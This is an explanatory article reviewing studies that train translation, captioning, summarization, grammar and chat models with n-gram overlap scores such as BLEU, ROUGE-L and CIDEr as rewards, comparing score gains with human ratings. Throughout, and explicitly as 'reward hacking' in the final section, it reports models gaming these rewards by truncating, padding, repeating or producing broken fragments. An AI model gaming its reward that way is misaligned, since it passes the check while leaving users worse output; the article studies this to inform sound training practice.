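Every method gained little on familiar text, so a real reward couldn't do much better than a constant one. On new text, the constant reward gave no improvement, while the BLEU reward added 2 to 7 points. Peakiness can't explain the BLEU reward's gains, because the constant reward increased the second model's peakiness more than any other method. Rescaling the rewards so that bad outputs got negative ones raised BLEU by 0.9 points over plain REINFORCE, with slightly less peakiness.

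Kiegeland and Kreutzer also checked whether low-ranked tokens can rise. When sampling was more random, more of the reference's tokens moved out of the lowest ranks. But on new text, making sampling more random lowered BLEU from 22.62 to 21.58, while making it less random raised BLEU to 23.82. Trying unlikely tokens can therefore lower BLEU when the model is still poor at the task.

The reply shows convincingly that models can learn from a BLEU reward, at least when the reward provides new information. It doesn't fully explain why training with a constant reward gained 0.4 points in one lab and almost nothing in the other, though the two groups used different data and settings. Both studies also conclude that a model needs a good starting point and that refining it on familiar data improves it little.

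Kiegeland and Kreutzer see the most promise in cases where developers can collect ratings but have no reference translations. Using BLEU as a reward doesn't fit this case, because every score requires a reference. When they trained the second model to imitate the same references directly, it reached 29.38, higher than with any of the rewards.

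## What happened when systems were trained to raise overlap

Training on an overlap score usually raises that score. People have to rate output from before and after training to show whether the text also improves, and many developers never arranged this. Where they did, raters found summaries much worse after training with the score as a reward, translations about the same and grammar corrections better.

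### Tuning that made translations too short

Minimum error rate training can set only a handful of weights, so many developers of statistical translation systems with hundreds of features turned to *pairwise ranking optimization* (PRO). PRO samples pairs of candidate translations of the same sentence and adjusts the weights so that the system ranks the one with the higher BLEU first. Because it compares single sentences, it uses BLEU+1, which applies add-one smoothing to every n-gram length, including unigrams.

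PRO tended to produce translations that were too short. The popular translation toolkit Moses had an option to correct the length by running a few rounds of minimum error rate training afterwards. Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2012), in *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations*, looked for the cause on two Arabic–English datasets. They tuned each system once on BLEU+1 and once on a score that pools a sentence's counts with those of other sentences, much as BLEU does over a test set. The table shows output length on the tuning data, as a share of reference length, and BLEU on separate test data.

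| Dataset | Length with BLEU+1 | Length with pooled BLEU | Test BLEU with BLEU+1 | Test BLEU with pooled BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, four references | 98.1% | 100.0% | 48.45 | 48.59 |
| Talks, one reference | 95.8% | 100.0% | 26.34 | 26.20 |
| Talks, tuning and test data swapped | 95.2% | 100.0% | 26.45 | 26.74 |

MIRA, a different tuning algorithm that normally gets the length right, also produced short output when Nakov and colleagues made it use BLEU+1. The main cause of the short output was therefore the score rather than the algorithm. Tuning on BLEU+1 did raise the score it optimized. The average sentence score on the tuning data was 0.4 to 0.6 points higher than with pooled BLEU.

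Part of the problem is that BLEU+1 smooths the precisions but not the brevity penalty. The smoothing adds one matching n-gram of every length, which implies a reference one word longer, but the penalty still uses the reference's real length. Three candidates for the reference "the doctor saw the patient this morning" show the effect.

| Candidate | BLEU+1 | BLEU+1 with one added to the reference length |
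|---|---|---|
| the doctor saw the patient on Tuesday | 0.680 | 0.590 |
| the doctor saw the patient on | 0.685 | 0.580 |
| the doctor saw the patient | 0.670 | 0.549 |

BLEU+1 is highest for the candidate that breaks off after "on". Dropping "Tuesday", which matches nothing in the reference, raises the precisions slightly more than it lowers the brevity penalty. Adding one to the reference length as well gives the complete sentence the highest score. When Nakov and colleagues made this correction, the output reached about 99% of the reference length on all three datasets, and test BLEU rose by 0.04 to 0.65 points.

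The rest of the problem comes from scoring each sentence separately. In pooled BLEU, an extra word in one sentence can make up for a missing word in another. With sentence-level scores, small shortfalls add up because an extra word in a sentence that is already as long as its reference can only lower the precision, even if the output as a whole is too short.

Nobody rated these translations, so the study shows a fault in the score but not how much it bothered readers. Guzmán, Nakov and Vogel (2015) warn in *Analyzing Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation* that PRO sometimes has the opposite problem and produces pathologically long translations.

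### Google's test with human raters

In the best-known test of whether people notice the difference, Wu, Schuster and colleagues compared the output of Google's 2016 translation system before and after the refinement with GLEU. The table shows BLEU scores on WMT's 2014 test sets. Single-model scores are averages over eight training runs, and each *ensemble* combines the predictions of eight models.

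| Language pair | Models | BLEU before refinement | BLEU after refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–French | Single | 38.95 | 39.92 |
| English–French | Ensemble | 40.35 | 41.16 |
| English–German | Single | 24.67 | 24.60 |
| English–German | Ensemble | 26.20 | 26.30 |

Refinement raised BLEU by about 0.4 points on the German development data, but the gain didn't carry over to the test set. The French gain did, so to compare the French ensembles, Google had people fluent in both languages rate translations of 500 sentences from 0 (complete nonsense) to 6 (a perfect translation). The average was 4.46 before refinement and 4.44 after. An older phrase-based system got 3.87, and the human reference got 4.82.

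Wu, Schuster and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Five hundred sentences may be too few, the gain of 0.81 BLEU may be too small for people to notice, or BLEU may not match quality as people perceive it.

The phrase-based system scored 37.0 BLEU, which was 3.35 points below the imitation ensemble, and its average rating was 0.59 points lower. At that rate, another 0.81 BLEU would be worth roughly 0.14 rating points. Whether 500 sentences were enough to detect such a gain depends on how much the ratings varied, and the paper gives no margin of error. If the difference between the two ratings of a sentence had a standard deviation of 1 point, the margin would be about 0.09, and a gain of 0.14 would probably have shown. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the margin would double, and the gain would probably not have shown.

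The result therefore can't distinguish between the three explanations. It shows only that any benefit to readers was small, not that refinement was useless. The estimate from WMT's 2025 data also suggests a small benefit, since people are likely to see a significant difference only when the gap reaches about 3 BLEU points. Google's raters also never compared the single models, where the gain was slightly larger.

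Google left refinement out of its production experiments because of these doubts. For English–French, refinement added about three days to six days of ordinary training. Without it, the production models still closed 58% to 87% of the gap in ratings between the old phrase-based system and human translators, depending on the language pair.

Two years later, Wu, Tian and colleagues trained Transformer models with BLEU as the reward, combined with some training to imitate reference translations. BLEU rose from 27.02 to 27.48 for English–German, from 34.12 to 34.63 for English–Chinese, and from 24.29 to 25.04 for Chinese–English. The German result shows that the language pair itself did not cause Google's failure to raise BLEU there. A stronger Chinese–English model, trained on additional text in each language, still gained 0.6 points. But the study reports no human ratings, and its gains are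 about as small as the one that Google's raters couldn't detect.

### Captions trained on CIDEr

Training on overlap raised the scores of image captions much more. Rennie and colleagues trained versions of one captioning model on four scores and tested each version on 5,000 images. The first row shows the results for the model they all started from.

| Training | CIDEr | BLEU | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
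|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 90.9 | 28.6 | 52.3 | 24.1 |
| CIDEr reward | 106.3 | 31.9 | 54.3 | 25.5 |
| BLEU reward | 94.4 | 33.2 | 53.9 | 24.6 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 97.7 | 31.6 | 55.4 | 24.5 |
| METEOR reward | 80.5 | 25.3 | 51.3 | 25.9 |

Each score is highest for the model that trained on it. Training on CIDEr also raised the other three scores, so its gain was not just a quirk of CIDEr's formula. Training on METEOR raised METEOR by 1.8 points but lowered every other score, including CIDEr by more than 10 points, so a developer who looked only at METEOR would have seen an improvement and missed the declines.

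On the official evaluation server for the COCO captions, an ensemble trained on CIDEr raised the best CIDEr score from 104.9 to 114.7. Rennie and colleagues didn't collect human ratings. Their impression was that all their systems wrote captions of similar quality for ordinary test images, and that reward training helped with unusual ones, such as a picture of a boat in an odd place. The best caption from one imitation-trained ensemble was "a blue of a building with a blue umbrella on it". After CIDEr training, the same kind of model wrote "a blue boat is sitting on the side of a building". The reward didn't help every model, though. After CIDEr training, a simpler model described the same picture as "a statue of a man on a bike with a building". These captions all describe one picture, so they are only an illustration.

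Rennie and colleagues also found that when they trained a model on CIDEr, they had to count the special token that ends each caption as a word when computing the reward. When they left it out, the model produced trivial fragments such as "with a" and "and a", which are very common in captions and so have a good chance of matching a reference. If the end token counts, a caption that stops after "with a" contains n-grams that no reference has, such as "a" followed by the end token.

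*Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (2016), from the same month, did include human ratings. It found that the usual caption scores correlate poorly with human judgment, so it trained on SPIDEr. This score adds CIDEr to SPICE, which compares the objects, properties and relations in two captions. Human raters preferred the resulting captions. This supports using a reward that measures more than n-gram overlap, but it isn't evidence that training on CIDEr alone improves captions.

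### Summaries with more overlap and worse sentences

The clearest case of harm comes from news summaries. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) trained a model on about 287,000 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. It compared imitation, self-critical training with ROUGE-L as the reward, and a mixture of the two. Five people rated the summaries of 100 test articles from 1 to 10 for readability and for how well they captured the important parts of the article.

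| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixture | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained only on the reward had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores but by far the lowest ratings, for both readability and relevance. The drop in relevance is harder to excuse, because ROUGE is meant to measure whether a summary includes the important content.

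The most common fault of the model trained to raise ROUGE was ending its summaries with a string of short, broken sentences. One summary, of an article about a motor race, began well but then continued "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." After a few more fragments, it ended with "In" and "And" as separate sentences. It scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, while the imitation model's summary of the same article scored 41.6. When Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE-2 as the reward instead, nearly all the summaries ran to the maximum length, and many stopped abruptly.

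The mixture eliminated the broken endings, presumably because no reference has a full stop after "Lewis Hamilton has". Its ratings were also slightly higher than the imitation model's, by about 0.3 points on both questions, though Paulus and colleagues give no margin of error for this gain. A readable summary can still be wrong. The mixture's summary of the same race called the driver Jenson Button the "team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", but the article reports only one race there, which Button failed to start.

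Later work tried to address the readability problem. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) left the reward-only model's scores out of its comparison because that model's summaries were hard to read. Its system uses reinforcement learning only to select sentences from the article, and a separate network rewrites them. This is a sensible precaution because a reward for selecting sentences doesn't train the rewriting network to end them midway. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) kept the reward for the writing but added two others, one that gives more weight to important words and one that depends on whether the summary follows from the reference.

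In both studies, people compared 100 summaries with those of an earlier system and preferred the new ones for relevance and readability. This shows that a system trained partly on ROUGE can write readable summaries. It doesn't show that the ROUGE reward made them better, because the earlier system was a different model from another group.

### Grammar correction, where people agreed with the score

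Sakaguchi and colleagues got a better result with the same basic approach. They trained two models to correct sentences by learners of English, one by imitation alone and the other by imitation followed by training with the grammar version of GLEU as the reward. People ranked the output of several systems on 200 test sentences and 200 development sentences, and a program turned the rankings into a rating for each system. Higher ratings are better, and zero has no special meaning.

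| Test output | GLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected sentences | 40.54 | −0.760 |
| Imitation | 52.75 | −0.110 |
| Imitation, then GLEU reward | 53.98 | 0.111 |
| Human corrections | 62.37 | 1.565 |

Reward training closed about 13% of the remaining gap to the human corrections, measured by either GLEU or human ratings. On the development sentences, the human rating rose by the same amount, from −0.052 to 0.169. Luck is a less likely explanation because the two samples agree, although the study gives no margin of error.

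Some of the gain could come from extra training, since the reward-trained model had 1.2 million updates (600,000 of imitation, then 600,000 with the reward) and the imitation model had 900,000. However, Sakaguchi and colleagues picked the best version of each model on the development data.

In training, the model learned from about 720,000 pairs of an original and a corrected sentence, most of them from a language-learning website. The four human corrections of each test sentence were used only for evaluation. They allow for more wordings, which makes the reported GLEU more trustworthy, but they can't explain why the training worked.

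A better explanation is that the task is narrow. A good correction keeps most of the learner's words, so two good corrections of a sentence share far more n-grams than two good summaries of an article, and a missing n-gram is more likely to be a real error. Unlike the reward for summaries, this reward also compares the output with the original, so it penalizes leaving "there idea" uncorrected more than choosing an unexpected synonym.

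The imitation model also had more room to improve. It had covered only 28% of the distance in human ratings from the uncorrected sentences to the human corrections, while Google's French ensemble had already covered 62% of the distance from the phrase-based system to the human translators. These percentages are measured from different starting points, but a model that still misses many plain errors can improve in ways that raise both human ratings and n-gram overlap.

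Even here, GLEU matched human judgments only roughly. Sakaguchi and colleagues report that it correlates highly with the human ratings, but much of that correlation comes from the uncorrected sentences, which ranked at the bottom, and the human corrections, which ranked at the top. Among the four older systems in the test, GLEU ranked only three of six pairs in the same order as people did, which is no better than chance. The reward-trained model also still got some meanings wrong. It corrected "the people money" to "the people 's money", but it changed a learner's "fish firming", presumably a misspelling of "fish farming", to "fish shops".

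### Selecting summaries without any training

When training on a score makes text worse, the cause may be the score or unstable training. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, ruled out unstable training by having one model write up to 2,048 summaries of each Reddit post and picking the one with the highest score. The score came from either ROUGE or a reward model they had trained on people's choices between summaries. People then compared each pick with the summary that the post's writer had provided.

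This procedure, called *best-of-N*, does not change the model. If the model writes a particular summary once in a million tries, picking the best of 2,048 makes that summary at most 2,048 times as likely. Bizarre output therefore stays rare, so best-of-N is a mild test of what a score rewards.

Choosing among more candidates with ROUGE at first gave summaries that people liked better, but the improvement stopped earlier and at a much lower level than with any of the reward models, and then quality fell. ROUGE did worse even though it had the advantage of comparing each candidate with the reference summary for that post, while the reward models use only the post and the candidate.

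Too much optimization also did harm when the target was the reward model instead of ROUGE, though the harm set in sooner with ROUGE. In a separate experiment, Stiennon and colleagues trained summarizers with increasing intensity on an early version of the reward model. Light training improved the summaries, but when the training went far enough, people came to prefer the summaries that the reward model scored lower.

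They also found that models trained on human preferences wrote summaries with slightly lower ROUGE than models trained by imitation, but people liked them much better. People preferred the summaries of a preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human reference in 61% of comparisons, compared with 43% for an imitation-trained model ten times its size. Preference training also made the summaries longer, and for a larger pair of models, length explained about a third of the difference in preference. When two summaries both came from imitation-trained models, ROUGE was higher for the one people preferred about 57% of the time. This fell to about 50%, or chance, when both came from a preference-trained model.

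Poor references are part of the problem with news summaries. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, people rated the reference summaries at 5.54 out of 7 and the first three sentences of the article at 6.23. Most of that gap came from length. But when Stiennon and colleagues examined 20 cases where raters strongly preferred the opening sentences, they found that the reference left out a key point in 13 and included information that wasn't in the article in 10. The references were highlights from the news sites, written for readers who had already seen the headline. Paulus and colleagues trained on the same kind of reference, so their reward measured closeness to summaries that were sometimes poor.

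### Harm, no effect and gain

The table groups the experiments by how the text changed. A higher score counts as an improvement only if people also rated the text higher.

| Experiment | Reward or selection score | Change in overlap | Change in human rating | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulus and colleagues, reward only | ROUGE-L | ROUGE-1 from 38.30 to 41.16 | Readability from 6.76 to 4.18, relevance from 7.14 to 6.32 | Harm |
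| Stiennon and colleagues, selection | ROUGE | Rises with the number of candidates | Rises briefly, then falls | Small gain, then harm |
| Wu, Schuster and colleagues, French ensembles | Google's GLEU | BLEU from 40.35 to 41.16 | From 4.46 to 4.44 | No visible effect |
| Paulus and colleagues, mixture | ROUGE-L and imitation | ROUGE-1 from 38.30 to 39.87 | Readability from 6.76 to 7.04, relevance from 7.14 to 7.45 | Probably a small gain |
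| Sakaguchi and colleagues | Grammar GLEU | GLEU from 52.75 to 53.98 | From −0.110 to 0.111 | Gain |
| Rennie and colleagues | CIDEr | CIDEr from 90.9 to 106.3 | None collected | Unknown |
| Wu, Tian and colleagues | BLEU and imitation | BLEU up by 0.46 to 0.75 | None collected | Unknown |
| Nakov and colleagues | BLEU+1 instead of pooled BLEU | Test BLEU between 0.29 lower and 0.14 higher | None collected | Output 2% to 5% too short |

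The size of the increase in overlap doesn't predict whether the output improves. Training on ROUGE-L alone raised ROUGE-1 by 2.9 points but made the summaries much worse, while a gain of 1.2 GLEU came with better grammar. In the successful cases, something besides the reward limited the output. Imitation did this in the mixed objective, and the learner's own sentence did it in grammar correction. Such a limit doesn't guarantee better output, since Google's objective also included imitation and its raters saw no difference.

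### Why the same faults recur

Much of the damage follows from the arithmetic of the scores. Take an overlap score that weights precision and recall equally, as the ROUGE scores of Paulus and colleagues do. If M items match, the reference has m items and the output has n, the score is F = 2M/(m + n). Suppose the model could add one more item that has a probability q of matching. The addition raises the expected score if

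$$\frac{2(M+q)}{m+n+1} > \frac{2M}{m+n}, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad q > \frac{M}{m+n} = \frac{F}{2}$$

At a ROUGE-L of 0.39, an extra word therefore needs only about a one in five chance of extending the match to raise the expected score. A 50-word summary uses "in", "and" and "the" several times, so a stray "in" at the end can easily meet that threshold. The score doesn't depend on whether the sentence is complete. For ROUGE-2, at a score of 0.16, an extra bigram needs only an 8% chance of matching, which fits the finding that a ROUGE-2 reward pushed nearly all summaries to the maximum length.

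METEOR's 2005 formula favours recall so heavily that adding a word raises the expected score, before the word-order penalty, if the word's chance of matching is more than a tenth of that score. For captions scoring around 0.25, adding almost any word with a 3% chance of matching would help. Long, padded captions would explain why training on METEOR lowered the other three scores, although Rennie and colleagues don't report the lengths.

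Google's GLEU is the smaller of n-gram precision and recall. When the output is shorter than the reference, recall is smaller, so any extra match raises the score. When the output is longer, precision is smaller, so adding an n-gram raises the expected score only if its chance of matching exceeds the current precision. The best length is therefore close to the reference's, and Google reported no problem with length after refinement.

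Repetition lowers the score only slightly, for similar reasons. Clipping counts a surplus repetition as a miss, with no extra penalty. In a 50-word summary with a 50-word reference, one wasted word lowers ROUGE-L by about 1%. Summarizers trained by imitation already tended to repeat phrases, and the reward did little to discourage this. Paulus and colleagues added a separate rule that no trigram could appear twice in a summary. The rule didn't prevent the scraps at the end, because those were all different.

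A reward based on matches also favours common wording. Suppose 80% of people would describe the animal in a picture as a "dog" and 10% as a "beagle". With BLEU, "dog" is eight times as likely to match, so it gets a higher reward on average, although "beagle" tells the reader more. CIDEr gives rare words extra weight, but often not enough to change this. If "dog" appears in the captions of one image in 20 and "beagle" in one in 1,000, their weights are log 20 ≈ 3.0 and log 1,000 ≈ 6.9. A match adds the square of the weight to the numerator of CIDEr's formula, so "dog" adds 0.8 × 9.0 = 7.2 on average and "beagle" adds 0.1 × 47.7 = 4.8. Dividing by the lengths of the vectors makes the difference larger.

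Training to raise overlap also reduces variety, because maximizing expected reward favours a single best-scoring output, while imitation spreads probability over the different things people wrote. Rennie and colleagues didn't count distinct captions, but their models' predictions became much more concentrated. For the picture of the boat, the words in the imitation-trained ensemble's best caption had a typical probability of 0.29 each. After CIDEr training, the new best caption's words had a typical probability of 0.82. Beam search, which searches among alternative captions, had raised the imitation-trained model's CIDEr score from 90.9 to 94.0, but the CIDEr-trained model scored 106.3 with or without it.

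## How to use overlap with a reference answer as a reward for a chat model

In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained chat models with BLEU as the reward. Their models performed nearly as well as models trained with a reward model, even though two good answers to the same question can share very few phrases. Later studies had less success with similar rewards.

### The recipe

Chang and colleagues started from *base models*, which have learned to continue text but have little or no training in answering requests. When they asked for headlines about bio-energy, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters, produced a programming exercise containing some Korean. They trained the models in four steps.

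1. Collect 50,000 prompts, each with a reference answer. These came from Tülu 3, a public training collection. People wrote about 45% of the references, and language models wrote the rest.
2. Have the base model answer every prompt, score the answers with smoothed BLEU, and keep the 5,000 prompts with the lowest scores.
3. Sample eight new answers to each of these prompts, up to 512 tokens long, and score each one with BLEU against the reference.
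4. Update the model with GRPO, using four prompts at a time. One pass through the 5,000 prompts takes 1,250 updates.

GRPO, short for "group relative policy optimization", is a form of the policy gradient that takes its baseline from the group of answers to the same prompt. Each answer gets an *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_8)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \ldots, r_8)}$$

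Suppose the eight answers get the BLEU scores below. Their mean is 0.12 and their standard deviation is 0.04.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Advantage | −1.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.5 |

The update makes every token of answers 6 to 8 more probable and every token of answers 1 to 4 less probable. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes two safeguards in the full algorithm, which limits how much one update can change the probabilities and penalizes the model for drifting from a fixed earlier version.

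Dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the relative differences between scores. If the eight scores ranged from 0.114 to 0.126 with the same relative spacing, the advantages would be identical, so chance differences in wording can change the model as much as real differences in quality. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, gives an example with right-or-wrong rewards, in which four attempts at a maths question score 1, 0, 0 and 1 and get advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. If all four were wrong, there would be no differences to learn from. BLEU, however, nearly always gives long answers different scores, so the model gets an update even when all eight are bad.

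### How well BLEU predicts what chat users prefer

Before training anything, Chang and colleagues checked BLEU against 889 choices by users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two chatbots' answers to their own question. They left out ties and had nine language models write reference answers. They took the answer with the higher BLEU score as the predicted choice.

| Way of choosing the better answer | Agreement with users |
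|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model | 60.9% |
| The longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | Over 72% |
| BLEU, five references by different models | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the largest reward model instead of 77.6%. Each percentage has a margin of error of about 3 points, so with either figure the sample is barely large enough to distinguish BLEU from the reward models.

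The comparison also favored BLEU, which scored each answer by its similarity to a strong model's answer, while the reward models had no reference. Part of BLEU's 74.2% therefore reflects the knowledge in the references from Claude and the other models. An average of BLEU and a reward model agreed with users better than either alone, which suggests that they measure different things.

Gemini was one of the strongest models, but its references were 4.5 times as long as the answers, compared with 1.6 times for Claude's. Across the reference models, agreement fell as this difference in length grew, with a correlation of −0.78. Chang and colleagues suggest that unmatched n-grams obscure the useful ones. The brevity penalty probably contributes too. It multiplies the score by a factor that rises as the answer gets longer, up to the length of the reference. Making an answer 10% longer raises this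 factor by about 50% when the reference is 4.5 times as long, compared with 16% for Claude's references. With very long references, choosing the answer with the higher BLEU score is therefore close to choosing the longer one.

In one example, a user asked for the world population in 2000, in both Ukrainian and English. An answer that gave the correct figure of 6.1 billion, under a heading for each language, had a BLEU of 0.18, while an answer with wrong figures had 0.10. Both the correct figure and the layout produced n-gram matches with the reference answer.

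In a larger sample of 18,219 pairs, BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code and did poorly on mathematics and reasoning. Equivalent expressions such as "1/2" and "0.5" don't match, and BLEU's tokenizer may handle equations badly. A wrong final number removes only a few matching n-grams from a long solution.

### What training on BLEU achieved

Chang and colleagues trained three models on the 5,000 selected prompts. The table shows averages over four chat benchmarks, all graded by the LLM judge GPT-4.1-mini.

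| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | Not tested |
| Imitation, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Imitation, 1,250 updates | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model (8 billion parameters) | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| The developer's own chat version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

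For Qwen2.5-7B, training with the BLEU reward closed most of the gap between one pass of imitation and training with the reward model. The smaller Qwen model gained only 3.7 points. Llama's base model could hardly handle chat prompts, so it was first trained to imitate all 50,000 references. The BLEU reward then added 3.1 points, slightly more than the reward model did and slightly less than another pass of imitation.

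The comparison with one pass of imitation favors the BLEU reward, because one pass involves far fewer updates. When Chang and colleagues gave imitation the same 1,250 updates as the BLEU reward, imitation scored higher on both Qwen models, by 1.2 and 3.9 points. They argue that no comparison of such different methods is completely fair. Still, a developer who already has the references could have done at least as well with the Qwen models by training them to imitate the references for longer, without sampling any answers.

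The choice of prompts mattered a great deal. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 prompts, Qwen2.5-7B reached 45.3 after training on prompts where the base model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores, 40.7 with random prompts and 33.4, below its starting point, with the highest-scoring ones. Training with the reward model worked about as well when prompts were selected by the reward model's lowest scores as when they were selected by BLEU.

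Chang and colleagues also changed the references in the 1,000-prompt experiment.

| References | Average score |
|---|---|
| Tülu 3 (people and language models) | 45.3 |
| Tülu 3 and four language models, five references per prompt | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

Training with Gemini's answers as references barely changed the model's performance. Those answers averaged 670 tokens, while the model could write at most 512 in training, so most of its answers were probably shorter than the reference and longer ones earned more reward simply for their length. The other references produced similar results to one another, even though Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a much weaker model than Claude.

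BLEU scores an answer much faster than a reward model does, but this shortens training only slightly because generating the answers takes most of the time. The fastest BLEU program took 0.8 milliseconds per answer, against 39 for the smaller reward model. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, measured 122.4 seconds per update with BLEU and 131.6 with a reward model of similar size, a saving of 7%. The developer saves more by not having to collect human preferences and train a reward model. References can be cheap by comparison, since Claude's answers to all 50,000 prompts cost $237.

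### Facts, habits and human raters

Optimizing n-gram overlap could easily have produced answers that sound right but get facts wrong. Chang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B with VeriScore, a program that extracts factual claims from an answer and checks them against web search results. The table shows the percentage of claims that the search results supported.

| Questions | Imitation | Reward model | BLEU reward |
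|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA (current facts) | 57.2 | 56.0 | 63.9 |
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 82.6 | 81.6 | 84.9 |
| AskHistorians | 48.4 | 45.0 | 49.4 |

An answer can do well on this measure by making few claims, so VeriScore's main score also rewards making enough of them. The model trained with BLEU scored highest on LongFact and AskHistorians, and tied with the model trained with the reward model on FreshQA.

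These results are encouraging, but VeriScore, the checker used, is imperfect. When asked about the oldest living person, all three models named Kane Tanaka, who died in 2022, and each gave a different wrong birth date. VeriScore still accepted the BLEU-trained model's claim that she was the world's oldest living person. It labelled the claim that she lived through the Great Depression as supported in one place and unsupported in another. It also doesn't test whether an answer addresses the question.

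The BLEU-trained Qwen models began 27% (7B) and 52% (3B) of their answers with "Certainly!", which opened almost none of the base models' answers. The word appears in under 1% of the references, so it can't have produced many matches. The models trained with the reward model began 35% (7B) and 71% (3B) of their answers with "Sure!". Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplified a slight tendency from Qwen's original training. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so an opener that tends to come before helpful answers is reinforced along with them.

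Two people compared 120 pairs of answers from two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, one trained with BLEU and the other with the reward model. They rated the BLEU-trained version's answer at least as good in 67.5% and 52.5% of pairs, counting ties in BLEU's favour. The second annotator preferred the other version's answer in 57 pairs, so if that person declared more than six ties, they preferred the BLEU-trained version less often. When both annotators had a clear preference, their agreement was only fair, at 0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both were co-authors of the paper, but they hadn't set up the task or seen any outputs before, and the answers were anonymous and stripped of openers like "Certainly!". The test suggests that the two versions are roughly comparable, but people never compared the BLEU-trained version with the imitation model or the starting one.

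### What happened when others tried it

Jiang and colleagues repeated the training with a BLEU reward, using GRPO on 10,000 randomly chosen prompts with reference answers written by GPT-4o-mini. They report an average score over five benchmarks. Li and colleagues used ROUGE-L as the reward, on models that the developer had already trained for chat. They report an LLM judge's ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

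| Study and starting model | Start | Overlap reward | Imitation | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang, Qwen2.5-3B base | 9.6 | 23.8 | 26.7 | 28.8 |
| Jiang, Qwen2.5-7B base | 11.6 | 31.6 | 36.3 | 37.3 |
| Jiang, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 40.9 | 39.4 | 43.1 | 44.3 |
| Li, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 3.21 | 2.62 | 2.57 | 3.79 |
| Li, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 3.59 | 3.37 | 2.59 | 3.99 |

Training with BLEU improved base models a lot, though less than imitation or a reward model did, and it made models that could already chat worse. Both studies propose their own reward, so they had less reason than Chang and colleagues to make overlap work as well as possible. For example, Jiang and colleagues didn't select hard prompts, though doing so had added almost 5 points in the earlier experiment.

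In Li and colleagues' study, the ROUGE-L reward also nearly doubled the share of repeated bigrams in the 3B model's answers, from 4.7% to 8.6%. Yet four of the study's authors, who rated answers to 150 prompts without knowing which model wrote them, scored this model at 3.31 and the starting model at 3.21. These raters disagreed far more with the LLM judge about the model trained with a reward model, whose answers averaged 710 words, up from 194 before training. The judge gave it an average of 3.99, the highest of all the trained models, while the raters gave it 2.55.

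*Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) used BLEU as the reward for a model that answers questions about speech, and compared it with ROUGE and METEOR. Each reward produced the best score on its own metric but usually worse scores on the others, and BLEU had the best average. These metrics compare text, so the average doesn't show which answers people would prefer.

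### Other ways to reward closeness to a reference

In Chang and colleagues' 1,000-prompt experiment, BERTScore, which compares token vectors, worked about as well as BLEU, scoring 44.2 when each prompt had five references. A reward that combined BLEU with ROUGE-L scored 41.6. Combining BLEU with the reward model scored 43.9, lower than BLEU alone, even though this combination had agreed best with Chatbot Arena users.

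Jiang and colleagues instead reward only the important words. A language model lists the key points a good answer must cover and picks keywords for each from the reference. The keywords make up about 15% of the reference text. The reward for each key point is the length of the longest common subsequence of keywords in the answer and the reference, divided by the length of the longer keyword list. Small programs also check style, such as length and formatting. Training this way raised Qwen2.5-7B's score to 39.8, compared with 31.6 when BLEU was the reward.

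The details of the formula matter. When Jiang and colleagues rewarded the share of keywords that appeared anywhere in the answer, the 3B model wrote extremely long answers to include more of them. Its average score fell from 31.1 to 17.8, about the same as with no keyword reward. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports similar reward hacking by a model trained to write critiques resembling people's. The model wrote far too many critiques when the reward was recall, and eventually began repeating the same critique when the reward balanced precision and recall.

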